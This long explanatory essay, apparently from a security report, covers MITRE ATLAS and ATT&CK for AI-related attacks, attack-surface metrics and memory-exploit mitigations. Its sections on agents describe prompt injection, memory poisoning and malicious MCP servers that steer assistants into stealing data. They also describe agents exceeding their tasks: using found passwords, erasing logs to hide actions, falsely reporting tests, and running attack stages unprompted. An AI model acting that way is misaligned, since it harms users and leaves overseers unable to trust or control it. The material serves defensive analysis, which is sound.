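ATLAS more readily includes attacks that nobody has yet seen in the wild. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "maturity" field for each technique, in which "feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work in an academic or research setting. Including such techniques makes sense for a technology with a short history of attacks, but a count of ATLAS techniques therefore combines observed attacks with possible ones. Users can now filter the list by maturity.

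Many of the recent entries concern AI agents. Zenity, a security company, worked with MITRE to adapt techniques from its own list of attacks on agents. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 14 new agent techniques from this work in October 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, with agents and language models as a major focus. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

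One of the new entries covers attacks on an agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one task to the next. An attacker who plants text there can influence what the agent does later, when the attacker is no longer involved. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to analyse incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The investigators mapped the incidents to techniques and looked for "chokepoints", steps that attackers depend on and where defenders could block several attacks at once.

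ATLAS is growing much faster than ATT&CK is now. It had 66 techniques in September 2025 and, by Vectra AI's count, 84 in November. Young catalogues often grow quickly while their editors catch up with what people already know, and ATT&CK itself went from 96 techniques in 2015 to 219 in 2018, partly by adding other operating systems. But the case for cataloguing behaviour depends on attackers reusing methods, and ATLAS has not been stable for long enough to show that they do so against agents.

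### When the agent exceeds its task

ATLAS treats an AI system as the target of an attack. A catalogue could also record what an AI agent does when it goes beyond its task, such as using passwords it happened to find, whether or not anyone is attacking it. These entries would help defenders limit the agent itself, whereas an entry on planting text in an agent's memory helps them keep attackers out.

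An attacker's misuse of AI and the AI's own initiative can occur in the same incident. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an unidentified intruder who used commercial AI to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and a water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. The AI identified a neighbouring industrial network without being prompted to look for one. Version 20 of ATT&CK includes a campaign that appears to be the same intrusion. A standard label for the discovery step would record that someone had discovered a network, but not that the AI had taken the initiative.

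Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how well ATT&CK describes attacks that involve AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 actions, all of which fitted existing ATT&CK categories. The method made a close fit more likely, because they chose accounts with enough detail to map to ATT&CK and extracted the techniques from written summaries. The result still suggests that people who use AI to attack computers mostly do what other intruders do.

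Version 18 of ATT&CK, which Guru and colleagues used, had no way to record how much of an attack the AI had run by itself. It had no entry for AI running a sequence of attacks or changing course without human direction. Guru and colleagues describe a spying campaign in which Claude carried out many stages of the attack and decided what to do next. The campaign used 30 techniques, a number comparable to that of many medium-risk accounts, yet it received the highest possible score on Anthropic's risk scale. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly related to the risk score (a correlation of 0.27). MITRE has since added techniques related to AI, so the gap may now be smaller.

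By MITRE's test, such behaviour could deserve an entry if defenders need a different method to detect it. Anthropic is developing separate signals for it, such as a long series of steps with no human intervention. Most of the rules that Virkud and colleagues studied match one action at a time, and the researchers found that some existing techniques had no rule because detecting them requires following a chain of events.

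All of this concerns people who misuse AI. An agent that exceeds an honest user's task has no criminal group behind it, and its goal may change with every assignment. The parts of ATT&CK that describe actions should still apply, because an agent that logs in to a machine it was not supposed to reach leaves the same traces as a human intruder, and the same rule can detect it.

Tactics are harder to apply because they describe why someone acted. Carbon Black has a rule that labels a Windows command for erasing a computer's logs as defence evasion. An agent might run that command to hide what it did, or because its user asked it to free disk space, and it may have permission to run it in either case. A company could forbid the command without knowing why an agent would run it, but it could not use the label as evidence of the agent's intentions.

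The lack of a stable goal may matter less than it seems. ATT&CK's tactics are short-term goals, such as obtaining passwords or access to another machine, and they do not depend on whether the intruder ultimately wants money or secrets. Agents with very different tasks may also find the same intermediate steps useful, in which case those steps would recur and a catalogue could list them. This expectation is reasonable but needs evidence from many agents and tasks. Some failures would also fall outside the tactics, such as an agent falsely reporting that it has tested a program, because they are not steps in breaking into a network.

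Agents also lack a group identity, which may make them harder to profile. Defenders use ATT&CK's group profiles to rehearse against a particular opponent, assuming it will behave much as it did before. The nearest equivalent for an agent might be a profile of a particular model with particular tools and instructions, but a developer can change any of these in a day, and the old profile may then be useless. The editors could still record the agent's behaviour, since ATT&CK already accepts evidence from intrusions that nobody has linked to a named group.

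Some existing lists include an agent's own conduct. The web page *MITRE ATLAS*, which is weak evidence because the site is anonymous, compares ATLAS with OWASP's list of risks for agents and finds that ATLAS only partly covers a category called "Rogue Agents". A single category is too broad for a developer to know what to monitor. Dividing it into techniques, the way ATT&CK's editors do, would require many detailed reports of what agents did. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, contained 1,366 incidents by March 2026. But Krawczyk and colleagues found that most of its reports give only basic facts, such as the date, the system and who was harmed, and that contributors seldom fill in the fields for the type of failure.

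## The case for reducing what an attacker can reach

In February 2002 Microsoft patched a flaw in the part of Windows that displays web pages. If a page contained an embedded object longer than 512 bytes, the object overflowed a buffer and could run an attacker's code. Attackers could deliver the page through a website or an email, but either way the attack worked only if the "Run ActiveX Controls" setting was on. Anyone who had already turned it off was protected from the flaw before Microsoft announced it.

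Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, use this flaw to show how one vulnerability can be open to attack through several channels. They argue that a defender can compare the security of two versions of a system, and improve it, by looking at what each exposes. A count of known bugs leaves out undiscovered ones, perhaps including the one an attacker will use. But a defender can count a machine's open channels, running programs and accounts without knowing about any bug.

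### Scoring Windows

Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, had listed 17 features of Windows that attackers were likely to use, and Pincus and Wing added three more. The list includes open network sockets, guest accounts, files that anyone can change, and scripts that run inside the browser or mail program. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the total score.

An open socket, through which a program accepts network traffic, adds 1.0. A service (a program that runs in the background) adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so a service that does both adds 2.1. An administrator can cut this to 0.4, without reading the service's code, by stopping it from starting automatically and moving it to an ordinary account.

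The scores roughly matched what users had experienced. Installing IIS, Microsoft's web server, sharply raised Windows NT 4.0's score, and NT machines with IIS were at far greater risk from the worms Code Red and Nimda than those without it. Windows 2000 came with IIS turned on. Many users whose machines were infected, including one of the paper's three authors, did not know they were running a web server.

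This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Howard and colleagues chose their 20 features from the history of attacks on Windows, so the score should fit that history fairly well. In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, Manadhata, Wing and colleagues (2006) also say that Howard's method relies on intuition and is hard to replicate, and they use a more systematic one.

### Methods, channels and data

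Manadhata and colleagues divide the attack surface into three sets. Methods are the functions in a program that receive data from outside or send it out. Channels are the connections an attacker can use, such as sockets. Data items are files and other stored data that the program shares with its surroundings, where an attacker might write something the program later reads.

Each item counts in proportion to the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of gaining access to it. For a method, the damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, since an attacker who takes over the method gains those privileges. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on its type, because a file can contain executable code and an entry in the Windows registry cannot. The effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs. If *d* is damage potential and *e* is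 effort, the attack surface is a triple of sums:

⟨ Σ d/e over methods, Σ d/e over channels, Σ d/e over data items ⟩

In an example with invented numbers, a photo-sharing program has 12 methods. Full privileges count as 5 and ordinary privileges as 2. Access open to anyone counts as 1, access that requires a login as 4, and access limited to administrators as 5.

- One upload method runs with full privileges and is open to anyone: 5/1 = 5.
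- Ten search methods run with ordinary privileges and require a login: 10 × 2/4 = 5.
- One settings method runs with full privileges and is open only to administrators: 5/5 = 1.

The methods' contributions add up to 11. The one channel and two files contribute 1 each, so the triple is ⟨11, 1, 2⟩. The upload method contributes 5, as much as all ten search methods together. If the developer makes it require a login and run with ordinary privileges, its contribution falls to 0.5 and the triple becomes ⟨6.5, 1, 2⟩. This change lowers the methods' total without removing any of the program's 12 methods or finding or fixing a bug.

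### Two FTP servers

Manadhata and colleagues applied the measure to ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two free programs for transferring files over a network. They are about the same size, at 28,000 and 26,000 lines of code. The researchers found the methods by searching for calls to standard input and output functions, and found the channels and files by watching the programs run.

| | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|
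| Entry and exit points counted | 107 | 119 |
| Method score | 312.99 | 392.33 |
| Channel score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| File access entries counted | 42 | 44 |
| Data score | 21.50 | 17.60 |
| Reports in MITRE's CVE list | 2 | 4 |
| Reports in the SecurityFocus database | 3 | 7 |
| CERT advisories | 0 | 1 |

ProFTPD exposes less through its methods, and Wu-FTPD exposes less through its files. The measure doesn't combine these results into an overall ranking. Manadhata and colleagues suggest that buyers choose ProFTPD if they mainly fear an attacker taking control of the machine, and Wu-FTPD if they mainly fear for the stored files.

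To test the measure, the researchers compared the two programs' method scores with published vulnerability reports. As they expected, the program with the larger score had more reports in all three databases. But the comparison covers only two programs with few reports each, and the databases may list some of the same flaws. ProFTPD's developers had also spent a long time fixing bugs in Wu-FTPD before they started again with security as a goal, so better code could explain ProFTPD's fewer reports just as well as a smaller attack surface could. The researchers claim only a partial validation.

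The calculation also contains errors. The published counts and weights give ProFTPD a method score of 322.0 and a data score of 18.9, instead of the reported 312.99 and 21.50. The rankings stay the same, but the gap between the data scores shrinks from 3.9 to 1.3.

### Disabling, removing and isolating

A score is useful if it helps someone decide what to close. The easiest step is to turn off features that most people don't use. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) advises installing only the parts of a product that the owner needs, so that less code is open to future attacks.

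Howard and colleagues measured the effect of Microsoft's "lockdown" checklists for disabling services, removing unnecessary accounts and tightening file permissions. The score fell from 598.3 to 395.4 (34%) on Windows NT 4.0 with IIS, and from 342.2 to 305.1 (11%) on Windows 2000. These falls are unsurprising, since the checklists removed things that the score counts. Code Red did not affect systems in these configurations, which is better evidence that the checklists helped.

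The side effect is that the features stop working. Owners who need them turn them back on, and the system can become as exposed as before. Howard and colleagues therefore think a safer default improves security overall only if most systems keep it.

Developers can also delete unneeded code, which is called debloating. Nobody can turn deleted code back on by mistake. But a program may need a rarely used routine in an emergency, so a developer who judges by ordinary use may delete too much. Deleting code that no attacker could reach shrinks the program but does little for security. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015), which estimates the attack surface from crash records, gives the example of installation routines that stay on a machine but never run again.

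Isolation keeps the feature but limits what an attacker gains by taking it over. In IIS 5.0 and earlier, add-ons that filter web requests always ran with the privileges of the operating system. In IIS 6.0 they ran by default under a more limited account. Howard's score did not reflect this improvement because it gave every such filter a weight of 1.0. Manadhata and Wing's ratio would reflect it, because a method with fewer privileges has less damage potential.

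### Weights, comparisons and single flaws

The weights are judgements, as their designers admit, and they can decide the result. The FTP study assigns an effort of 3 to a file that needs a logged-in user's access. If that figure were 2, Wu-FTPD's data score would rise to 19.6, above the 18.9 that the published counts give for ProFTPD, reversing the data ranking. The access levels would still be in the same order, and nothing in the study shows that 3 is better than 2. The method ranking would not change.

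Adding counts of different features into one total also hides differences between systems. Howard and colleagues describe two systems, one with many instances of one exposed feature and none of a second, and the other with many of the second and none of the first. With equal weights both get the same total, although they need different defences. Howard and colleagues recommend comparing the number of sockets, services or accounts separately, and they warn against comparing Windows with Linux, because attackers use different features of each. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) scales a measure based on the damage-effort ratio to run from 0 to 1. The ratio contains no information about how often attacks happen, so the score is not a probability of attack, though it may look like one.

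A program with a small attack surface can also have a fatal flaw. A program with a single method, open to anyone and running with full privileges, would have a method score of only 5 under the FTP study's weights. If that method has a buffer overflow, an attacker may take over the machine. The score measures how much of the program is exposed, not how well it is written. This is a serious limitation for anyone who needs to know whether a system is safe, but less so for a team choosing between two designs of the same product.

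### The attack surface of an AI agent

The three sets have fairly natural equivalents in an AI agent. Its methods are its tools, such as functions for sending email or editing files. Its data items are the web pages, messages and documents it reads. Its channels include every route it can use to send something out, even a request to load an image from a website.

Connecting an agent can lower the effort term, though. Suppose that only a logged-in employee can send email from her account. Under the FTP study's weights, an outsider needs an effort of 3, the value for a login, to do the same. The employee then connects an agent that reads her incoming mail and can send replies. The outsider may now need only to write to her, which anyone can do, so the effort falls to 1 and the sending function counts three times as much. The function has not changed, and the agent uses a valid login. OpenAI's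 *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take.

The software developer Simon Willison identified the most dangerous combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three properties that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
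- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

An agent asked to summarise a web page may also have access to the user's private data and be able to send email. An attacker who controls the page can then use prompt injection to make the agent find the private data and email it out. In a real case Willison describes, a single connector for the code-sharing site GitHub could read public comments that an attacker might have written, open private projects, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

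Like the composite weaknesses in CWE, this attack needs all its parts at once, so a defender can stop it by removing any one of them. Vendors have usually blocked the channel for sending data out, which works however the malicious instruction is worded. Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of such instructions, because an attacker can keep trying until one of the other 5% works.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must have supervision from a person or some other reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files on an attacker's instructions.

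Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to control through a spam message. Its designers can give up any one property:

| Property they remove | What changes for the user |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders |
| Private data | The agent works in a test environment, without the real inbox |
| External communication | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

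Each choice leaves some risk. A trusted friend may forward an attacker's text or lose control of an account. An agent without access to private data can still send spam. Users may approve drafts without reading them, as Meta acknowledges. Meta also says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that works only with trusted input follows the rule but could still delete the wrong database.

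Removing a property does stop some failures that involve no attacker. For example, an agent that cannot send email will not send one by mistake. This matters for AI failures in general, because the developer doesn't have to know whether a harmful action would come from an attacker, a misunderstanding or the model's own initiative. But users give up more than they did with Windows, where people lost nothing when a web server they had never heard of stopped running. Someone may want an email agent because it can read and answer mail from strangers, and Meta admits that some sought-after uses will not fit the rule easily.

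### Putting a number on an agent's tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, count the tools available to an agent at each step of a task and weight each one by its risk. A tool that only reads has a risk of 0. One that makes a reversible change, such as creating a draft, has a risk of 1, and one that sends, deletes, shares or pays has a risk of 4. They chose 4 so that one irreversible action outweighs two reversible ones. The weighted attack surface is the sum of these risks, so an agent that can read, draft, send and delete email scores 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

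An agent that is only summarising a message doesn't need to draft, send or delete anything. Iyer and Babu's system hides risky tools until the task requires them and a trusted source has authorised their use. For example, the sending tool appears only after the system has confirmed the recipient. While the agent reads the message, the risky tools are absent, so an instruction hidden in the message cannot trigger them, and the agent's score is 0 instead of 9.

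In tests with seven commercial and open models on the paper's own benchmark, the system eliminated both unauthorised access to high-risk tools and the high-risk actions that injected instructions were meant to cause. Agents still completed the tasks that needed authorisation. But the defence failed when an injected instruction could forge the authorisation. The system also doesn't stop an agent from misusing an authorised tool, for example by entering the wrong amount in a payment tool.

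The score also misses dangerous combinations, as Iyer and Babu acknowledge. Suppose an agent has one tool for reading private files and another for fetching web pages. Someone who counts both as reading would score the agent 0. Yet a web page can contain malicious instructions, and the address the agent requests can carry stolen data to the attacker's server, so the two tools together give the agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

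Users can create such combinations without noticing, because many assemble their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) shows how a server for weather reports can be used to steal banking data. The weather server could not contact the banking server, but it could instruct the AI assistant to do so. Two servers that are acceptable separately may therefore be dangerous together, and the attack surface of the whole agent is more than the sum of the servers' scores.

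*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examines 1,360 MCP servers for the capabilities that such attacks combine. It finds tools that take in outside content on 121 servers (9%), tools that reach private data on 149 (11%), and tools with network access on 89 (7%). Each capability is fairly uncommon, but a user who connects just one server of each kind has all three.

Even the number of servers is hard to establish. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 active servers on the internet in July 2026, while an estimate from May had put the number of MCP-related endpoints above 21,000. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan, 193 were missing from the next, three days later, so a company that measures its agents' surface once a year will probably be working from an outdated list. *Ads for Agents* (2026), which looked for advertising in tool responses, tried 332,130 endpoints in November,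 and 101,363 of them listed their tools without requiring a password. Many of these may be public services meant to be open.

### When one tool is a shell

A shell lets an agent run any command that its account on the computer permits, so this one tool may let it read files, delete them, contact other machines and write new programs. Under Iyer and Babu's rules, a shell would presumably have the highest risk, 4. An agent with separate tools for sending email, deleting files and sharing files scores 12. If its developer replaces all three with a shell, the score falls to 4, although the agent can now do much more.

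Howard's measure had a similar problem with sockets, since a socket counted as 1.0 whether it carried one simple protocol or several complex ones. The error is much larger for a shell, because the damage it can do depends on the files, passwords and network connections available to the account that runs it. A shell in a sealed container with no passwords and no network is quite limited, but the same shell on a programmer's laptop may reach the company's production systems. A useful measure would have to weight these two shells very differently.

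*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) measures reach directly, for agents that analyse data. Its "blast radius" has five levels, and an attack's score is the highest level that any unauthorised effect reaches. At the lowest level the attack has no effect, and at a higher one it reaches the agent's container but not the machine outside. The researchers tried 14 attack techniques on six systems. The score distinguishes the sealed container from the laptop, but someone has to carry out attacks to obtain it. Even if none of the 14 techniques gets out of a container, another might, so the result again depends on which exploits the testers know.

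A developer can avoid that dependence by listing everything the shell's account may read, change or contact, then removing permissions. The list will be much longer than a list of tools, and it will change whenever the agent installs a program or finds a password in a file.

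## The case for mitigations that block whole categories of attack

An attacker who reaches a buffer overflow still has to take several steps to gain control of the program, and exploits for quite different flaws share many of those steps. An exploit mitigation aims to make one of the shared steps fail. If it succeeds, exploits that rely on that step fail too, including those for flaws that nobody has found yet. The attacker may still be able to crash the program, but can do nothing more.

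### The steps of a memory exploit

Programs keep track of their data, and of the instructions they should run next, with pointers, which are stored memory addresses. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a survey of attacks and defences, describe how attackers use a memory error to take over a program. The attacker has to:

1. make a pointer invalid, for example by moving it past the end of a buffer
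2. get the program to read or write memory through that pointer
3. change a second pointer, one that leads to code, such as a return address
4. know which address to put there
5. get the program to follow the changed pointer
6. have the program run harmful instructions at that address

A complete defence at the first two steps would stop every exploit of this kind. For existing C programs, SoftBound comes close. It checks each use of a pointer and has been formally proved to catch every access outside a buffer's bounds, but it slows programs by 67% on average. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences that slow programs by more than about 10% are rarely widely adopted. Vendors therefore mostly chose faster defences that act on later steps, and each of these works only if the attacker needs the step it blocks.

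### A canary beside the return address

In the earlier example of a 24-character name in a 16-character buffer, the extra characters overwrote the return address. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) describes a compiler change that makes programs place a value, called a canary, between the buffer and the return address. An overflow that writes through memory in order has to overwrite the canary first. The program checks the canary before it uses the address, and shuts down if the value has changed.

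Cowan and colleagues wanted to stop attacks that had not yet appeared. To simulate this, they collected published exploits, confirmed they worked, then recompiled the vulnerable programs with StackGuard and ran the exploits again. StackGuard contained no information about any of the flaws, and it prevented every exploit they studied from taking over the machine. In one case the flaw was in a shared library, so they had to recompile that as well. Another success was partly luck, since the exploit never touched the return address. It changed a different pointer and failed because StackGuard's canary had shifted the layout of memory.

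StackGuard's designers assumed that an attacker can only write to memory in sequence. They acknowledged that a stray pointer could alter any location. Attackers can also use indexing errors to choose where a write lands and skip the canary. StackGuard had a stronger mode that made the return address read-only, but ordinary writes to nearby memory then took about 1,800 times as long.

In *Re: StackGuard*, posted to a security mailing list, Newsham (1997) raised the broader objection that the tool protected only the return address, while overflows can damage other things. Cowan (1997) agreed in his reply, but expected StackGuard to stop many future attacks on the return address. In the same exchange, Steve Bellovin recalled the first overflow he knew of, in an early version of Unix, where the input buffer was next to a flag that recorded whether the user had logged in. An attacker who changed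 that flag did not need to alter a return address. Nearly thirty years later, attackers were still getting past new defences by changing only data.

### Data that cannot run as code

In most overflow exploits of the 1990s, the attacker's input contained a short program, and the new return address pointed to it. In May 1997, the pseudonymous programmer Solar Designer (1997) released a Linux patch in *Non-executable stack* that stopped the processor from running anything stored on the stack, the area of memory that holds return addresses and many buffers. Operating systems later extended this into a rule called W⊕X ("write xor execute"), under which a program can write to a page of memory or run code from it, but not both. Processors enforce the rule themselves, so it barely slows programs down. Browsers need exceptions because they turn JavaScript into new machine code while they run.

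Non-executable memory stops attackers who have to inject their own code, but a running program already contains a lot of code. Almost every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, which has a function that runs any command it is given. In a return-to-libc attack, the attacker replaces the return address with the address of such a function. In June 1997, Solar Designer wrote in *Non-executable stack patch* that this method could get around his defence, though the attacker would need to know the exact version of the library. In August he published a working exploit, along with a fix, in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*.

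Removing the dangerous functions from the library does not solve this, because an attacker can do without calling any function at all, as Shacham (2007) showed in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*. His method, return-oriented programming, uses fragments of existing code called gadgets. Each gadget is a few instructions long and ends with a return instruction, which the attacker uses to move on to the next. On x86 processors, which most PCs use, an instruction can begin at any byte, so a processor that starts reading in the middle of one instruction may read a different one. Some gadgets therefore consist of instructions that no programmer or compiler intended to put there. With enough gadgets, an attacker can carry out any computation. *Return-Oriented Programming*, the later full paper, extends the method to SPARC, a very different kind of processor.

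W⊕X still did what its designers intended, since injected code would not run. Attackers had stopped needing it.

### The arithmetic of hidden addresses

To reuse code, an attacker has to know where it is in memory. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes this harder by loading libraries and other parts of a program at unpredictable positions. With *n* random bits, there are 2ⁿ possible positions.

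Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested this on the Apache web server, running on a version of Linux that gave libraries 16 random bits. A wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, and the server replaced it with another that had the same layout. An attacker could therefore rule out each position after trying it. If there are *N* positions, the right one is equally likely to come up on the first guess, the second, or any other up to the last, so the expected number of guesses is:

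(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2 ≈ 2ⁿ⁻¹

If the layout changes after every guess, a failed guess rules nothing out. Each guess has a 1/N chance of success, so the expected number of guesses is N, or 2ⁿ with n random bits. This only doubles the attacker's expected work compared with a fixed layout, the same benefit as adding one random bit.

| Random bits | Expected guesses, fixed layout | Expected guesses, layout changes each time | Average time, fixed layout |
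|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 216 seconds |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 58 minutes |
| 28 | 134,217,728 | 268,435,456 | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

Shacham and colleagues measured an average of 216 seconds over ten trials, which ranged from 29 to 810 seconds. The other times assume the same rate of guessing. The researchers considered an attack on 28 bits infeasible. A determined attacker could wait the ten days it would take, but the server would crash about 150 times a second throughout, and its owner would probably notice.

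A crash alarm makes this protection much stronger if there are enough random bits. Suppose the alarm goes off at ten crashes a minute, so the attacker makes only nine guesses a minute. The attack then takes an average of two and a half days with 16 bits and 28 years with 28 bits. But if the alarm shuts the server down, anyone who can crash it ten times in a minute can take the website offline.

The formula for a changing layout also applies to canaries, which StackGuard picks at random each time a program starts. Cowan thought that 4 billion guesses at a 32-bit canary would succeed with a probability "approaching one". The probability is actually about 63%, because the canary changes at each start and a wrong guess therefore doesn't rule out that value for the next attempt.

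### One leaked address

All these figures assume that the attacker has to guess. Standard ASLR moves a whole library without changing the distances between its functions, and an attacker can measure those distances in another copy.

Suppose one function is 2,000 bytes from the start of the library and another is 7,000. If the program reveals that the first is at address 812,000, the library must start at 810,000, and the second function is at 817,000. The attacker has found it without guessing, and using 40 random bits instead of 16 would not have made this any harder.

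ASLR therefore depends on attackers being unable to read the program's memory, but the flaws it guards against often let them read it. Szekeres and colleagues explain that an attacker can turn any memory corruption error into a leak. They list six exploits from 2011 and 2012, against programs including Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash, that beat both ASLR and non-executable memory. All six leaked an address and then reused existing code. None depended on changing a return address, so canaries did not stop them either. In five of the six, the attacker's script ran inside the target program, where it could read the leaked address and prepare the rest of the exploit.

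Researchers responded by shuffling smaller pieces of code, such as individual functions or short runs of instructions, so that a single leak would reveal less. But an attacker who can leak memory repeatedly can still find what they need. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert note in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (2026) that it took over a decade of research to show that randomising code could not stop code reuse on its own.

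### Checking where a program jumps

Control-flow integrity works even if the attacker knows every address. A compiler determines which destinations the source code allows for each jump that depends on a pointer, and the program stops if it is about to jump anywhere else. The system can keep a protected second copy of return addresses, called a shadow stack, and compare the two copies before each return.

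Restricting a program's jumps to allowed destinations stops most jumps into the middle of a function, which return-oriented programming relies on. But if the check allows 40 destinations, an attacker may still be able to send the program to the wrong one. Suppose a program uses a pointer to decide which function to run when a user clicks a button. If "show help" and "delete account" are both allowed destinations for that pointer, an attacker may be able to replace the first with the second. *The Dynamics of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, published ten years after Shacham's paper, reports that attackers could easily find whole functions to reuse in this way, even in programs with the best defences against code reuse.

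Data-only attacks avoid the check. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a program that stores whether the user is an administrator as true or false. An overflow changes false to true, and the program then grants the user an administrator's powers. The program makes only jumps that the source code allows. To protect only the important variables, a defender has to know what each one means in that program, and protecting all of them adds almost as much overhead as full memory safety. Jacobs and colleagues describe work by Hu and others showing that, in some real programs, an attacker can even carry out arbitrary computations by corrupting data alone.

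### Signed pointers and tagged memory

Pointer authentication, available on newer Arm processors, adds a short cryptographic signature to a pointer and checks it before the program uses the pointer. An attacker without the key can't easily forge an address. But the attacker may be able to copy a correctly signed pointer to another place, and a data-only attack may not change any signed pointers.

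Memory tagging acts earlier, when the program reads or writes through a bad pointer. With Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, the processor gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags, and the program's pointers to that block carry the same tag. If an overflow runs into a neighbouring block with a different tag, the processor detects the mismatch. It can also catch a program using a pointer to memory it has already freed, if the block has since received a new tag. If tags are random, a bad access has a 1 in 16 chance of matching anyway, and an attacker who can read the tags does not need to rely on chance.

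In September 2025 Apple announced the most ambitious use of this idea so far, for its A19 phone chips and later its M5 computer chips. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* presents the system as the result of five years of work on hardware and software. It has three parts:

- The processor checks tags synchronously, which means that it stops a bad access as it happens. In the cheaper asynchronous mode it reports the error later, and an attacker may be able to act first.
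- The system keeps different types of data in separate areas of memory, so that an attacker has more trouble putting one type where the program expects another.
- Further protections keep the tags secret, since leaked tags would undermine the defence much as leaked addresses undermine ASLR.

Apple had been working on the second part for years. It introduced typed allocation to the iPhone's kernel, the core of the operating system, with iOS 15, and had converted an estimated 95% of the kernel's code by iOS 16, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025). Witts (2025), in *Apple's New iPhone Brings Major Security Advances To Fight Spyware*, reports that the full system covers the kernel and over 70 other components.

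Apple tested the system by trying to rebuild earlier exploit chains, which are sequences of exploits that together take over a device. An attacker can usually replace a patched memory flaw with a new one and keep the rest of the chain. Apple's engineers could not restore any of the chains this way because the system blocked too many of the other steps. The result did not depend on which flaw the attacker had, so this is close to a direct test of the case for mitigation. But Apple was testing its own product, and engineers who spent five years on a defence may not think of every way around it.

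In May 2026 Calif, a small security company, announced an exploit that gets around memory tagging on a Mac. It starts from an ordinary user account on an M5 machine and ends with full control of the system, even though tagging is active in the kernel. It is a data-only attack that combines two flaws, which the team found on 25 April with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The team had a working exploit by 1 May. ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026) lists the other defences the exploit got past, including read-only areas for the kernel's most sensitive data and a separate monitor that blocks unauthorised changes to memory permissions. Calif withheld its 55-page technical report until Apple could fix the flaws, so outsiders cannot check from the announcement how each defence failed.

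The two results are compatible because Apple tried to rebuild old exploit chains against iPhones, while Calif built a new one for a Mac. Calif's chain also starts from an account that a remote attacker would first have to obtain. Calif says that Apple never meant the system to be "hacker-proof". Even so, the exploit shows that tagging has not ended memory-corruption attacks on the kernel.

### When an assumption stops holding

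A mitigation can also fail when it is used in a new setting that lacks a protection it depends on. Control-flow integrity protects the pointers that lead to code, but it assumes that attackers cannot rewrite the code itself. Its designers take this for granted because W⊕X, which prevents such rewriting, has long been standard on ordinary processors. Graphics processors, which run much of today's AI software, lack W⊕X, so an attacker could bypass the pointer checks by overwriting the instructions.

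Jacobs and colleagues found such gaps by modelling memory attacks as a graph. Its points are things an attacker can do, such as reading a secret address, and its lines are the actions that lead from one to another. For each of 40 defences, the researchers removed the actions it blocks, and a program checked whether the attacker could still reach a harmful goal. Without W⊕X, every defence against hijacked control flow failed, while those that prevent bad memory accesses were unaffected.

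Combining defences can also create gaps. Control-flow integrity protects C code, and the Rust language rules out most memory errors by design, so each is safe when used alone. But in a program that uses both, an attacker may corrupt a pointer in the C part that the Rust part later follows without checking. The researchers' program identified 55 minimal combinations of defences that fully protect C code in the model, but only four of them remained safe alongside Rust.

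The graph could help designers find such problems before attackers do, because building it requires them to state what each defence depends on. Jacobs and colleagues also argue that it would have revealed several known bypasses in advance, though this is easier to claim in hindsight, since they built the graph from published attacks. They accept that no such model can be complete, so someone may still find an action it omits.

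### What bypasses cost the attacker

One reading of this history is that attackers have beaten every widely used mitigation. Szekeres and colleagues said this in 2013 of the mitigations then in use, and Calif's 2026 exploit gives the view some support. The defences protected against unknown flaws but not against unknown ways of exploiting them. Anyone who needs assurance that a skilled and patient attacker will fail should take this reading seriously.

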